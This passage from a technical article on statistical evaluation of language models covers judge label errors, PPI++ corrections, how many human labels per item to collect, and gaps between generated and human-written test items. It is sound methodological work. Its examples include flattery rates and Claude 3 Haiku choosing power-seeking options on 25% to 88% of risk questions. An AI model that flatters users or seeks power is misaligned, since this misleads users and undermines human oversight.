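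PPI++ with separate samples got the direction of the gap right but estimated it as about three times too large. Doubling the labels hardly changed the estimates, and three of the four PPI++ intervals in biology missed the true gap. The relabelled third was probably unrepresentative. With J close to zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the relabelled questions, and it estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at about 81%, compared with 77% on the test questions. Since Fiedler used a single random split, these misses are not independent failures of the method.

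The mathematics results show that label error can make one model look significantly better when two models are nearly tied. J was higher and more similar across the two models, but both judges' labels still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically equal, and the shared correction enlarged that lead. The PPI++ estimates of the gap were close to zero, and their intervals contained the true gap.

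Fiedler's formula for the error from borrowing another model's error rates explains why a small mismatch matters. If ΔSe and ΔSp are the model's own sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, and J is the borrowed value, the corrected rate has a bias of

(θ·ΔSe − (1−θ)·ΔSp)/J

In the running example, B's specificity is 0.88. Using A's specificity of 0.95 instead makes B's corrected rate too high by 0.80 × 0.07/0.85, or 6.6 points. For Gemma 3 in mathematics, with Mistral Large as the judge, the formula predicts an error of −5.4 points, which is most of the −7.3 points that Fiedler observed.

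A raw comparison can also be right by luck. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw gap in law was +2.5 points, almost exactly the true +2.6, although the judge overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points. Across Fiedler's four subjects, which included engineering, and two judges, the raw gap had the wrong sign in five of eight cases. In law and engineering, all the PPI++ intervals contained the true gap.

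To test whether sharing is justified, Fiedler suggests relabelling some responses from each model, estimating J for both, and calculating a confidence interval for the difference. In biology, the intervals clearly excluded zero, which is strong evidence against sharing. An interval that includes zero doesn't establish that sharing is safe, as the mathematics results show.

It is better to also compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because differences between the models can cancel in J and still leave a bias. If sensitivity is five points higher on one model and specificity is five points lower, J is the same for both, but the shared correction is wrong by 5/J points. With Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in sensitivity did not. With Gemma 4, the separate intervals for sensitivity and specificity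 also included zero, yet the shared correction still failed.

The test also requires much of the labelling that sharing would save. To have an 80% chance of detecting that specificity is 0.95 on one model and 0.88 on the other, people would need to label about 245 responses without flattery from each model, which means labelling over 300 responses per model in total. With about 435 labels per model and a very large noisy set, separate PPI++ corrections would have an 80% chance of detecting the true five-point gap. Sharing is therefore useful mainly when a researcher has already found the judge stable on a group of models and wants to compare them again.

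### What happens when people correct the labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known study of label errors and rankings, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowdworkers reviewed them. Despite the title, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged for 34 models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10, both image datasets.

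The rankings did change on the images whose original labels were wrong. On those images, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. By corrected accuracy, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. This may be because larger models learn and repeat the systematic mistakes in their training labels, but Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. The selection of images may also have contributed, because the algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag ImageNet labels and propose corrections, which could favour ResNet-50 and similar models.

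*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a coding benchmark, argues that label errors affect comparisons when models have learned them, so models that never trained on the faulty labels can still be compared fairly. This is more reassuring for a new behaviour test than for a published one, whose answer key may have entered the training data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) agreed with 78% of detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. Contamination is one possible explanation, but whatever the cause, errors in the key raise that model's score more than its competitors'.

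Later corrections have mostly changed scores more than rankings. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model couldn't classify. About 32% of its images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo scored 103 models against the classes that people had found in each image. The new ranking still closely matched the old one (Kendall's tau was 0.93, where 1 means identical), and the top ten models moved by at most two places. *RePOPE* (2025), which relabelled a yes/no test about objects in images, also found that precision and recall changed while the rankings on both stayed roughly similar.

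A physics test gives a clear counterexample. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks and compared three models before and after correction. The order stayed the same on four of them. On PHYBench it changed considerably:

| PHYBench | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
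| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

The original grader compared formulas by rule and often rejected correct answers written in an equivalent algebraic form. Its sensitivity therefore depended on how a model wrote its answers. The 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol disappeared when a better grader assessed the answers.

The audit could have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, because on four benchmarks, including PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that this model had failed, and Ansari and colleagues then removed the faulty ones. This can't explain why the order changed on PHYBench, where removing 13 of 100 questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's original score to at most 30.5% and left Gemini with at least 38.5%. The order also changed on UGPhysics, where removing 18 questions could explain why GPT-5.6-Sol went from 3.5 points behind Gemini to 1.2 points ahead.

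Label errors especially affect the ranking of the best models, because these models make few real mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised a group of popular benchmarks and found that the average number of model errors often fell by more than half. When most recorded failures come from faulty items, the ranking of the best models depends largely on how each one happens to answer those items.

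### Bias that more comparisons can't reveal

Some rankings come from pairwise verdicts, in which a judge reads two responses and picks the better one. If the judge prefers elaborate answers, a researcher might try to estimate that preference from the verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the verdicts alone don't contain the necessary information. In the usual model, the chance that the judge prefers response a to response b depends on

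(q_a − q_b) + c(x_a − x_b)

Here q is the quality of a response, x is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and c is how strongly the judge prefers elaborate responses. The expression does not change if we add any amount to q for every elaborate response and subtract the same amount from c. An unbiased judge reading excellent elaborate responses therefore gives the same pattern of verdicts as a biased judge reading mediocre ones. In 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about c.

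Statistical software can still return an estimate by adding the assumption that elaboration and quality are unrelated. In tests that Xu and colleagues designed to make this assumption true, the correction raised the share of the best five responses out of 30 that were found by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges. It made little difference for most of the strongest judges, which were already accurate. On SummEval, where people did rate longer summaries higher, the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

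A researcher can get the missing information by showing the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The versions are equal in quality, so the verdict depends on the judge's preference for elaboration and on which version came first. Showing each pair in both orders separates these two effects. A researcher who suspects that a judge mistakes one model's wordiness for flattery could run a similar test by shortening the responses without changing how flattering they are.

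The other way is to obtain trusted verdicts on a few pairs and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 10 or more trusted pairs, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. Because the trials came from only 60 sets of responses, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. When the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with 10 trusted pairs and 59% with 40.

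## Is it better to label more items once or fewer items several times?

So far we have assumed that human labels are correct, but people make mistakes too. A common remedy is to have several people label each item and use the majority label. With a fixed number of labels, this means labelling fewer items. Suppose a researcher can pay for 900 labels, each of which has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not the behaviour is present. They could label 900 items once each or 300 items three times each.

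### The answer depends on the aim

A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the three labels are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% and raises Youden's J from 0.80 to 0.944.

Voting is better if the researcher estimates the behaviour rate without correcting for label errors. At a true rate of 20%, 900 single labels give a bias of 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 points, and a standard error of 1.5 points. With 300 triple-labelled items, the bias is 1.7 points and the standard error is 2.4 points. The typical error is 6.2 points for single labels and 2.9 points for triple labels.

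Single labels are better for finding out which of two models shows the behaviour less often. Label error shrinks the measured gap between the models to J times its true size, so n items with imperfect labels are worth about n × J² perfectly labelled ones. On this measure, 900 items labelled once are worth about 900 × 0.8² = 576 perfectly labelled items, and 300 items labelled three times are worth about 300 × 0.944² = 267.

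| Labels per item | Items | Majority wrong | Typical error, uncorrected rate | Typical error, label error rate known | Items × J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10% | 6.2 points | 1.8 points | 576 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.8% | 2.9 points | 2.5 points | 267 |
| 5 | 180 | 0.9% | 3.1 points | 3.1 points | 174 |

Labeling each item once can give a more accurate uncorrected rate than voting over several labels per item. This happens with fewer than about 95 labels in total, because sampling error then matters more than bias, and at a true rate of 50%, where misses and false alarms cancel.

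The same choice arises when people relabel a sample to correct a judge. PPI++ removes the judge's error relative to the human labels, but not the error in those labels. In this example, the corrected estimate would centre on 26% with one label per item and on 21.7% with the majority vote of three labels per item.

### Why single labels win a comparison

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, it is better to label each item once than to label fewer items several times, provided the label budget is large enough. The theorem also applies to a behaviour test in which each model picks one of two options per item and people label which option is harmless. The better model is the one that picks the harmless option more often.

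When two models differ on an item, the one that matches the label gets a point, so a wrong label gives the point to the wrong model. Dorner and Hardt ask how likely the better model is to get more points.

A first argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that an average is far from its expected value. Here, the bound on the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially as n × J² grows. Going from one label per item to a majority of three multiplies J by 1 + 2q(1−q), where q is the chance that a single label is right. This factor is at most 1.5, and it is 1.18 in the example. Labelling three times as many items has the same effect as multiplying J by √3, or about 1.73, so it always lowers the bound more.

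This isn't a proof, because it compares two upper limits, and one may be much closer to the actual probability than the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, a result from the theory of large deviations, which studies the probability of very unlikely averages. It gives the exact exponential rate at which the chance of a wrong result falls. If the better model gains a point on a share x of items, the worse model on a share y, and neither on the remaining share z, each additional item eventually multiplies that chance by about

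2√(xy) + z

The two models from the previous section flatter on 25% and 20% of items and differ on about 18% of them. With single labels, x = 0.1084, y = 0.0684 and z = 0.8232, so each item multiplies the chance of ranking the models in the wrong order by 0.9954. Three single-labelled items reduce that chance by about 1.4%, while one triple-labelled item reduces it by only 0.6%. For a total of 900 labels, the chance is about 0.2% with single labels and 2.5% with triple labels.

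The rest of the proof shows that single labels keep this advantage at every level of label quality. When labels are right only half the time, voting doesn't improve them, so three items are worth exactly three times as much as one. Dorner and Hardt then use derivatives to show that voting never matches single labels as q rises towards 1.

The theorem makes these assumptions about the labels:

- Each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and different people's errors on an item are independent.
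- Labels are at least as accurate on items where only the better model is right as on items where only the worse model is right. Otherwise label errors could favour the worse model, for example because it trained on the faulty labels.
- Voting works less well when some items are much harder than others, and this loss must not fall disproportionately on the items where only the worse model is right.

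The models' errors may be correlated with each other and with the label errors. The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for budgets of any size. They checked almost five billion combinations of settings and found no meaningful exception when the assumptions held. Labeling each item once was also better in two thirds of the combinations that violated the second assumption.

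The theorem doesn't directly apply to free-text responses, because people have to label each model's response separately, but single labels have a similar advantage. With flattery rates of 25% and 20% and different items for each model, single labels carry about 1.95 times as much information as triple labels.

Dorner and Hardt say that several labels per item may also be worth having when the goal is a precise estimate of a single classifier's error rate, the counterpart of a behaviour rate, or when items are expensive even before anyone labels them. In the example, three labels per item become the better way to compare models when an unlabelled item costs more than about 4.1 times as much as a label. Generated items cost far less than that, but items written by experts could cost that much.

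Another suggestion is to get two labels per item and add a third only if they disagree, which might narrow the gap. In the example this takes 2.18 labels per item on average, so 900 labels cover about 413 items with the accuracy of a full majority of three. For the comparison, those items are worth 368 perfectly labelled ones, still well below the 576 from labelling 900 items once. For an uncorrected rate, the typical error falls from 2.9 points with three labels on every item to 2.6.

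### If the label error rate is known

Voting over several labels per item makes an uncorrected rate more accurate because it reduces bias. A researcher who knows the label error rate can instead remove the bias with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Single labels then also give a better estimate of the rate, with a typical error of 1.8 points compared with 2.5 for voting.

The researcher doesn't need to know the label error rate exactly. If they assume that 8% of labels are wrong when the true figure is 10%, single labels still give a smaller typical error than voting, at 2.3 points against 2.5. If they assume 7%, voting is slightly better.

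Labelling a few items twice is enough to estimate the error rate, ε. Two independent labels with this error rate disagree on a share 2ε(1−ε) of items, which is 18% when ε is 10%. The researcher could label 600 items once and another 150 twice, again using 900 labels, and work out ε from the disagreements. The corrected rate then has a typical error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the error from labelling every item three times. If misses and false alarms occur at different rates, estimating the two rates separately takes three labels per item.

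### If people share a misconception

Everything so far assumes that people make independent mistakes. If most of them misread the same items, asking more people doesn't help.

Suppose half of the wrong labels come from 5% of items that every labeler gets wrong, and the rest are independent. Each label is still wrong 10% of the time, but a majority of three is wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%. The typical error of the uncorrected rate rises from 2.9 points to 4.2. If all the mistakes are shared, voting has no effect on label quality, and triple labels give a slightly larger error than single ones (6.5 points against 6.2) because they cover fewer items.

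Shared mistakes also mislead a researcher who estimates the error rate from how often labelers disagree. In the half-shared case, two people disagree on only 9.5% of items, which suggests an error rate of 5%. In the fully shared case they never disagree, so the labels look perfect.

Dorner and Hardt avoid this problem by defining the true label as the one a majority of all possible labellers would choose, so a misconception held by most labellers counts as true. If the true label is instead the one careful people would choose under a written definition, someone better informed has to check some of the labels, including unanimous ones. In the study of TikTok comments described in the first section, the expert disagreed with 3.7% of the crowd's unanimous labels.

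### Experiments on items and raters

The most direct experimental support for single labels comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Professional translators marked errors in the systems' output, with three translators rating every system's translation of each of 181 documents. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and called a ranking stable if every significant difference in one simulated study had the same direction in another.

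In both language pairs, studies that rated n documents once were consistently more stable than studies that rated n/2 documents twice. Unlike in the theorem, the ratings were numerical scores, which Riley and colleagues averaged instead of taking a vote. Averaging makes the result easier to explain. For a fixed number of independent ratings, the rating noise in the overall average is the same however the ratings are distributed, but the noise from differences between documents falls as more documents are rated. The comparison is less informative about untrained raters, who may be much noisier.

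Other simulations seem to suggest the opposite. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical models to seven datasets of human ratings, mostly of offensive or hateful text. They simulated a panel of K people rating each item, an ideal model whose K responses came from the same distribution as the people's, and a worse model whose average response was slightly off. They then checked whether a significance test could tell the two models apart.

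When they scored each model by the distance between its average response and the average human rating, 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each. With a moderate difference between the models, the best design used 100 ratings per item on six of the seven datasets. They conclude that more items are better than more ratings per item when the score is the number of items on which each model comes closer to the human ratings. Their results for that measure are less clear, since the best design also used 100 ratings per item on six datasets.

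Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categories, such as toxic or not toxic, and to five sets of labels. They scored the models in four ways, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy checks whether the model's most common answer matches the people's. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the people's. The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference was significant, with the best number of labels per item in brackets. In these simulations, 30% of the worse model's answer distribution was noise.

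| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best in four of the five cases, which is consistent with the theorem. On the toxicity data, with 2,500 labels in total, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one label per item, 65% with 10 and 41% with 100. The last figure is below half presumably because many comparisons on only 25 items end in a tie.

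The exception is the set with 12 categories. In the fitted data, the most common answer gets only about 27% of the labels, so a single label usually differs from it. This violates the theorem's first assumption, and Dorner and Hardt leave the case of more than two categories open.

For total variation, the best designs used 40 to 240 labels per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) draw the same distinction, recommending more items to test whether a model matches the majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

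These designs use very few items, which is a reason for caution. At 120 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover about eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 labels cover one tweet. This works in the simulation because the worse model is worse in the same way on every item. If a model flatters mainly on certain kinds of request, a sample of eight items could easily include none of them. The simulations also have each model give K responses per item, so raising K changes the models' answers as well as the quality of the human labels, whereas in the theorem each model gives one fixed answer.

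### Raters who label many items

The earlier simulations also treat every label as if it came from a new person. In practice one person labels many items, and a lenient rater is lenient on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this simplification by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In one dataset, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In another, each batch of 20 comments had one group of people who rated the toxicity of all 20.

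Keeping track of raters made the differences between models harder to detect. On the toxicity data, finding a significant difference in accuracy took 2,500 labels instead of 500, although one label per item was still best. On the chatbot data, 5,000 labels were enough either way, but the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When the score was instead the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the people's, the best number of labels per item rose from 40 to 100.

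Some of the accuracy results conflict with the theorem. The best number of labels per item was 40 on the chatbot data and 100 on the cross-cultural data. The figure of 100 is doubtful because the study's results for accuracy differ from those for weighted recall, which, as defined, should always equal accuracy. Weighted recall reached significance with 5,000 labels at one per item, while accuracy needed 10,000 labels at 100 per item.

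The chatbot result could also be explained by the larger number of raters. The same K people label every item in the simulation, so raising K adds both raters and labels per item, and the simulation can't separate the two effects. Suppose the true rate is 20% and raters' false-alarm rates vary with a standard deviation of five points. If one person labels all 900 items, that person's leniency or strictness adds a typical error of 4 points. If 30 people label 30 items each, the typical error from this source falls to 0.7 points, even though each item still has only one label.

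A researcher comparing models should also have the same person judge all the models' responses to an item. If one model's responses go mostly to a lenient rater, that model gets an unfair advantage. In Riley and colleagues' simulations, keeping each document with one rater made the English–German rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning translations freely.

### If disagreement is the thing to measure

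If a researcher wants to know how people's opinions divide rather than which verdict is right, the best design depends on which feature of the disagreement matters.

If θ is the average share of people who see flattery in a response, it is best to label as many items as possible once each, because a random person's verdict is an unbiased estimate of that share. In the first example, 10% of the verdicts were errors, and the 26% estimate was six points too high. With θ defined this way, 26% is correct, and a majority vote would bias the estimate down to 21.7%.

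However, one label per item can't show whether people disagree. If 20% of responses are labelled as flattery, everyone might agree on which ones, or a fifth of people might see flattery in each response. Two labels per item are enough to estimate how often people disagree overall.

Finding out which items divide people takes many more raters per item. If 60% of people see flattery in a response, the share estimated from 3 raters has a standard error of 28 percentage points, which falls to 15 with 10 raters and 7 with 50. Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* found a similar range for models trained to predict how people's answers divide. About 10 annotators per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the distribution of answers, but identifying the items that cause disagreement took 20 to 50.

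The choice also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one model correctly predicts that 60% of people will see flattery in that response, and another predicts 90%. If each label counts as 0 or 1, the average absolute distance from a single label is 0.48 for the correct prediction and 0.42 for the wrong one, so the wrong prediction scores better. With squared distance, the averages are 0.24 and 0.33, so the correct prediction scores better. A researcher who uses squared distance can therefore label many items once each to compare such predictions.

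One test can combine both approaches. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses majority votes for questions on which annotators largely agree, such as whether content is political (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81). For questions with low agreement, it compares the model's answers with the full distribution of human labels.

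## What if the generated items differ from the human-written ones?

So far, the clean set and the noisy set have come from the same population, so wrong labels have been the main source of bias. But in a large test set, a model often writes the items as well as labelling the responses. If the generated items differ in topic, tone or format from the ones the researcher cares about, the model under test may behave differently on them, and the estimated rate would then be wrong even if every label were correct.

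### Label bias and the population gap

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model flatters people who write their own requests. These requests are the target population, and the true rate on them is θ = 0.20. On generated requests, the true rate is θ_G = 0.26. The error of a rate p̂ measured on generated items is

p̂ − θ = (p̂ − p) + (p − θ_G) + (θ_G − θ)

The three bracketed terms are the sampling error, the label bias and the population gap. Increasing N shrinks only the sampling error, and relabelling removes only the label bias.

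With the judge in the running example, the expected measured rate is p = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.26 = 27.1%. The label bias is 1.1 points and the population gap is 6, for a total bias of 7.1 points. Even an unlimited number of these items would therefore give an estimate no more accurate than one from 0.16/0.071², or about 32, clean items from the target population. If people relabelled every response perfectly, that limit would rise only to 0.16/0.06², or about 44 items.

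If people relabel 300 of 10,000 generated items, PPI++ gives an estimate of about 26% with a standard error of 1.4 points. Its 95% interval is valid for the rate on generated requests, but it contains the target rate of 20% only about 1% of the time.

Correcting the labels can move the estimate further from the target. A judge that misses 23% of flattery and raises no false alarms would measure 20% on the generated items, because its misses happen to offset the population gap. Correcting its labels would raise the estimate to 26%.

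### Why a separate human-written set can't correct the labels

PPI and PPI++ add λ(p̂ − g) to the human share h, where p̂ is the judge's rate on the noisy set and g is its rate on the relabelled sample. They are unbiased only if p̂ and g have the same expected value. That may not hold if a researcher with 300 human-written items and 10,000 generated ones uses the human-written items as the relabelled sample.

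Here the two expected values differ. Even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets, it records flattery on 22% of the human-written items and 27.1% of the generated ones. PPI then gives 20% + 5.1% = 25.1%, and PPI++ with a weight of 0.79 gives 24.0%. Neither matches the true rate for human-written items (20%) or generated ones (26%). Rogan–Gladen gives 26%, which is correct for the generated items. The 300 human labels alone would have given an unbiased estimate of the target rate, but adding the generated items biased it.

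*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a guide to using PPI++ for model evaluation, assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Its "synthetic data" is machine labels on real inputs. One experiment randomly split the ImageNet validation images into a small labelled part and a large unlabelled part, which ensured that the assumption held. Adding the machine labels made the estimate about as precise as using 50% more human labels would have. This result doesn't apply to inputs that a model wrote from scratch.

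Generated inputs can help if each one comes from a particular real input. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) starts with a large collection of real texts, a few of which people have labelled. A model writes a companion to each real text and labels the companion. For a simple rate, the method amounts to using the same formula, with g measured on the companions of the human-labelled texts and p̂ on the companions of all the texts. If the labelled texts are a random sample, p̂ and g have the same expected value, however unrealistic the companions are. Useless companions get a weight near zero in large samples. But the method requires a large collection of real inputs, which researchers who turn to generated items may not have.

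### Anthropic's risk questions in two versions

The best available comparison for behaviour tests comes from the advanced-AI-risk questions that Perez and colleagues released, because people and a model both wrote questions for the same 16 categories. In the 2024 re-examination that found the faulty items and inverted keys described earlier, the rates measured on the two versions differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. At a true rate of 20%, a 23-point gap would mean that any number of generated items estimated the rate only about as accurately as three clean ones.

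The largest difference was on power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking option on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones. This difference may come from label errors rather than a population gap, because power-seeking was one of the two categories with an inverted key. If the inversion affected the 88%, Haiku really chose the power-seeking option on 12% of the generated questions, 13 points below its rate on the human-written ones. Comparing raw rates can't separate label bias from a population gap, so someone has to check the keys first.

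The versions also differed in format. The human-written questions ended with "Answer:" and had up to eight options, while the generated ones lacked that ending and had only two. A model that picks at random shows the behaviour on half of two-option items, but on only an eighth of eight-option items with one matching option. The wording differed too, and a simple classifier could tell the two versions apart with 99% accuracy from numerical representations of their text. This accuracy doesn't show whether the differences changed the models' behaviour.

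Having a newer model rewrite the questions closed most of the gap, reducing the difference in rates to 2 or 3 points. At a true rate of 20%, that would raise the ceiling to between 178 and 400 clean items. But the reduction required prompts that steered the model towards the topics of the human-written questions. The researchers left those prompts out of their final version because the human-written questions didn't necessarily cover every topic of interest.

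### Generated and human-written versions of ability tests

More evidence comes from tests of ability, where the rate is the share of correct answers. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4-Turbo to generate new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). They kept only generated items that one of them judged valid and whose answers at least two of three annotators agreed on. The table compares five models' scores on the main questions:

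| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier for every model. On DROP, the gap averaged about 21 points but was similar for all five models, so their order stayed the same. On CondaQA, it averaged only 7 points but ranged from 0.4 to 14.3, and GPT-4o went from last place to first. Like label bias, such a gap changes a ranking only if it differs between models by more than their true scores do. The samples were small, with standard errors of about four points on the human-written CondaQA questions, so some of the change in order may be due to chance.

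These gaps appeared even though the generated items looked good. When 16 language-processing researchers compared the two versions without knowing which was which, they judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid and 58.1% of the human-written ones. Checking the quality of individual items doesn't show whether the whole set is easier or covers different material.

A generated test can be reliable for some comparisons and not for others. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering, using about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions on each of four document collections. The two sets of questions ranked the systems similarly on most measures when the systems differed only in how they retrieved documents, but the rankings often disagreed, and some were partly reversed, when the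 systems used different language models. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and reference answers, which may have favoured models with a similar style. However, with only four or five systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes the rank correlation considerably.

The most favourable results come from Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They generated multiple-choice questions from the passages behind existing human-written tests. The two versions ranked models in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 across the tests, compared with 0.61 for open-ended questions. The correlation between accuracies was 0.74 for multiple choice, but even a perfect correlation would not rule out a large gap between the two versions' scores, since adding 20 points to every score on one version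 leaves the correlation unchanged.

The correlation between accuracies also depended on which model wrote the questions. It fell to 0.28 with GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote long, detailed questions that nearly every model answered correctly. Majurski and Matuszek also had a language model rewrite most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, which may have made them more like the generated questions than human-written questions usually are.

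### Estimating the gap and combining the two sets

A researcher who has both kinds of items can estimate the population gap by running the model on both and subtracting the rates. With 300 clean items from the target population and 10,000 perfectly labelled generated items, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.16/300 + 0.1924/10,000) ≈ 2.35 points

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the estimated gap comes from the clean set. If the true gap is 6 points, a typical 95% interval would run from 1.4 to 10.6 points, and the researcher would have a 72% chance of detecting the gap. With only 44 clean items, the size at which the two sets are equally accurate, that chance falls to 17%. So when the clean set is small enough for the generated set to be the better choice, the researcher usually can't tell how large the gap is.

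Subtracting the estimated gap from the generated rate doesn't help either. The gap is the generated rate minus the clean rate, so the subtraction returns the clean rate with its original standard error.

A weighted average of the two rates can do slightly better by accepting some bias in return for a lower variance. Let G be the population gap, V the variance of the clean rate and V_G that of the generated rate. If the generated rate gets weight w and the clean rate gets 1 − w, then

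MSE = w²(G² + V_G) + (1−w)²V

and the best weight is

w = V/(V + V_G + G²)

For G = 0.06 and 300 clean items, the best weight for the generated set is 0.13, which reduces the typical error from 2.31 points to 2.16. Adding the generated set improves the estimate as much as adding 44 clean items to the original 300 would.

This gain requires knowing the size of the gap. If the researcher assumes a gap of 3 points when it is really 6, the weight rises to 0.37 and the typical error rises to 2.65 points, which is worse than using the clean set alone. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) covers the general problem and recommends comparing any combination with the unbiased estimate alone.

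One option is to put the estimated gap into the formula for the weight. With 300 clean items, this gives typical errors of:

| | No gap | 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean set alone | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Weight from the estimated gap | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |

The estimated weight helps if the true gap is below about 3.4 points and hurts if the gap is larger. The harm fades for very large gaps because the weight falls towards zero.

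An ordinary confidence interval around a weighted average would also be misleading, since it ignores the remaining bias. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a safer method that relies on the real data when the synthetic data is poor. It keeps the error rate below a chosen bound without assuming anything about the synthetic data. But the possible gain is limited, because at best the method is about as powerful as using the real data alone with a slightly higher permitted error rate. Raising that rate from 5% to 7%, for instance, would shorten a standard interval by only about 8%.

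### Learning the gap from earlier tests

If the clean set is too small to measure the gap, a researcher may be able to learn its likely size from other tests that have both human-written and generated versions. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) shows how to use these tests to build a confidence interval for the rate that a human-written version of the new test would have given. In the simplest form, the researcher subtracts the generated rate from the human-written rate for each earlier test and sorts the differences. The ends of the interval are the new test's generated rate plus a low and a high value from the sorted list.

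The guarantee depends on the tests being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new test is no more likely than any earlier one to show an unusual difference. A 95% interval also needs at least 39 earlier tests, and with exactly 39 it runs from the smallest difference to the largest.

For the sixteenth category of Anthropic's risk questions, the method would have 15 earlier categories to use, enough for an 87.5% interval at best. For Claude 3 Haiku, a single category with a difference of −63 points would put the lower end 63 points below the generated rate. An interval that wide is useless for most purposes, but it reflects how unreliable those questions were. The method works whether the differences came from inverted keys or from the questions themselves, as long as the new category is subject to the same problems.

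Tan and Zrnic tested a version of the method on American survey questions about how warmly people feel towards various groups, using a GPT model to simulate the respondents. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were far too narrow and missed the true averages. Intervals based on 33 earlier tasks were wider and contained the true averages about as often as intended.

Huang and colleagues instead deliberately keep the number of simulated responses small, so that sampling error is large enough to cover the gap. In the running example, an interval from 44 generated items would contain the target rate about 85% of the time, while an interval from 10,000 would almost never contain it.

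A researcher who also has some clean items can calculate one 97.5% interval from them and another from the earlier tests, and keep only the values in both. The result has at least 95% coverage. If the earlier tests are uninformative, the interval is only modestly wider. With 300 clean items, it extends about 5.2 points to each side instead of 4.5.

### The parallel with very large surveys

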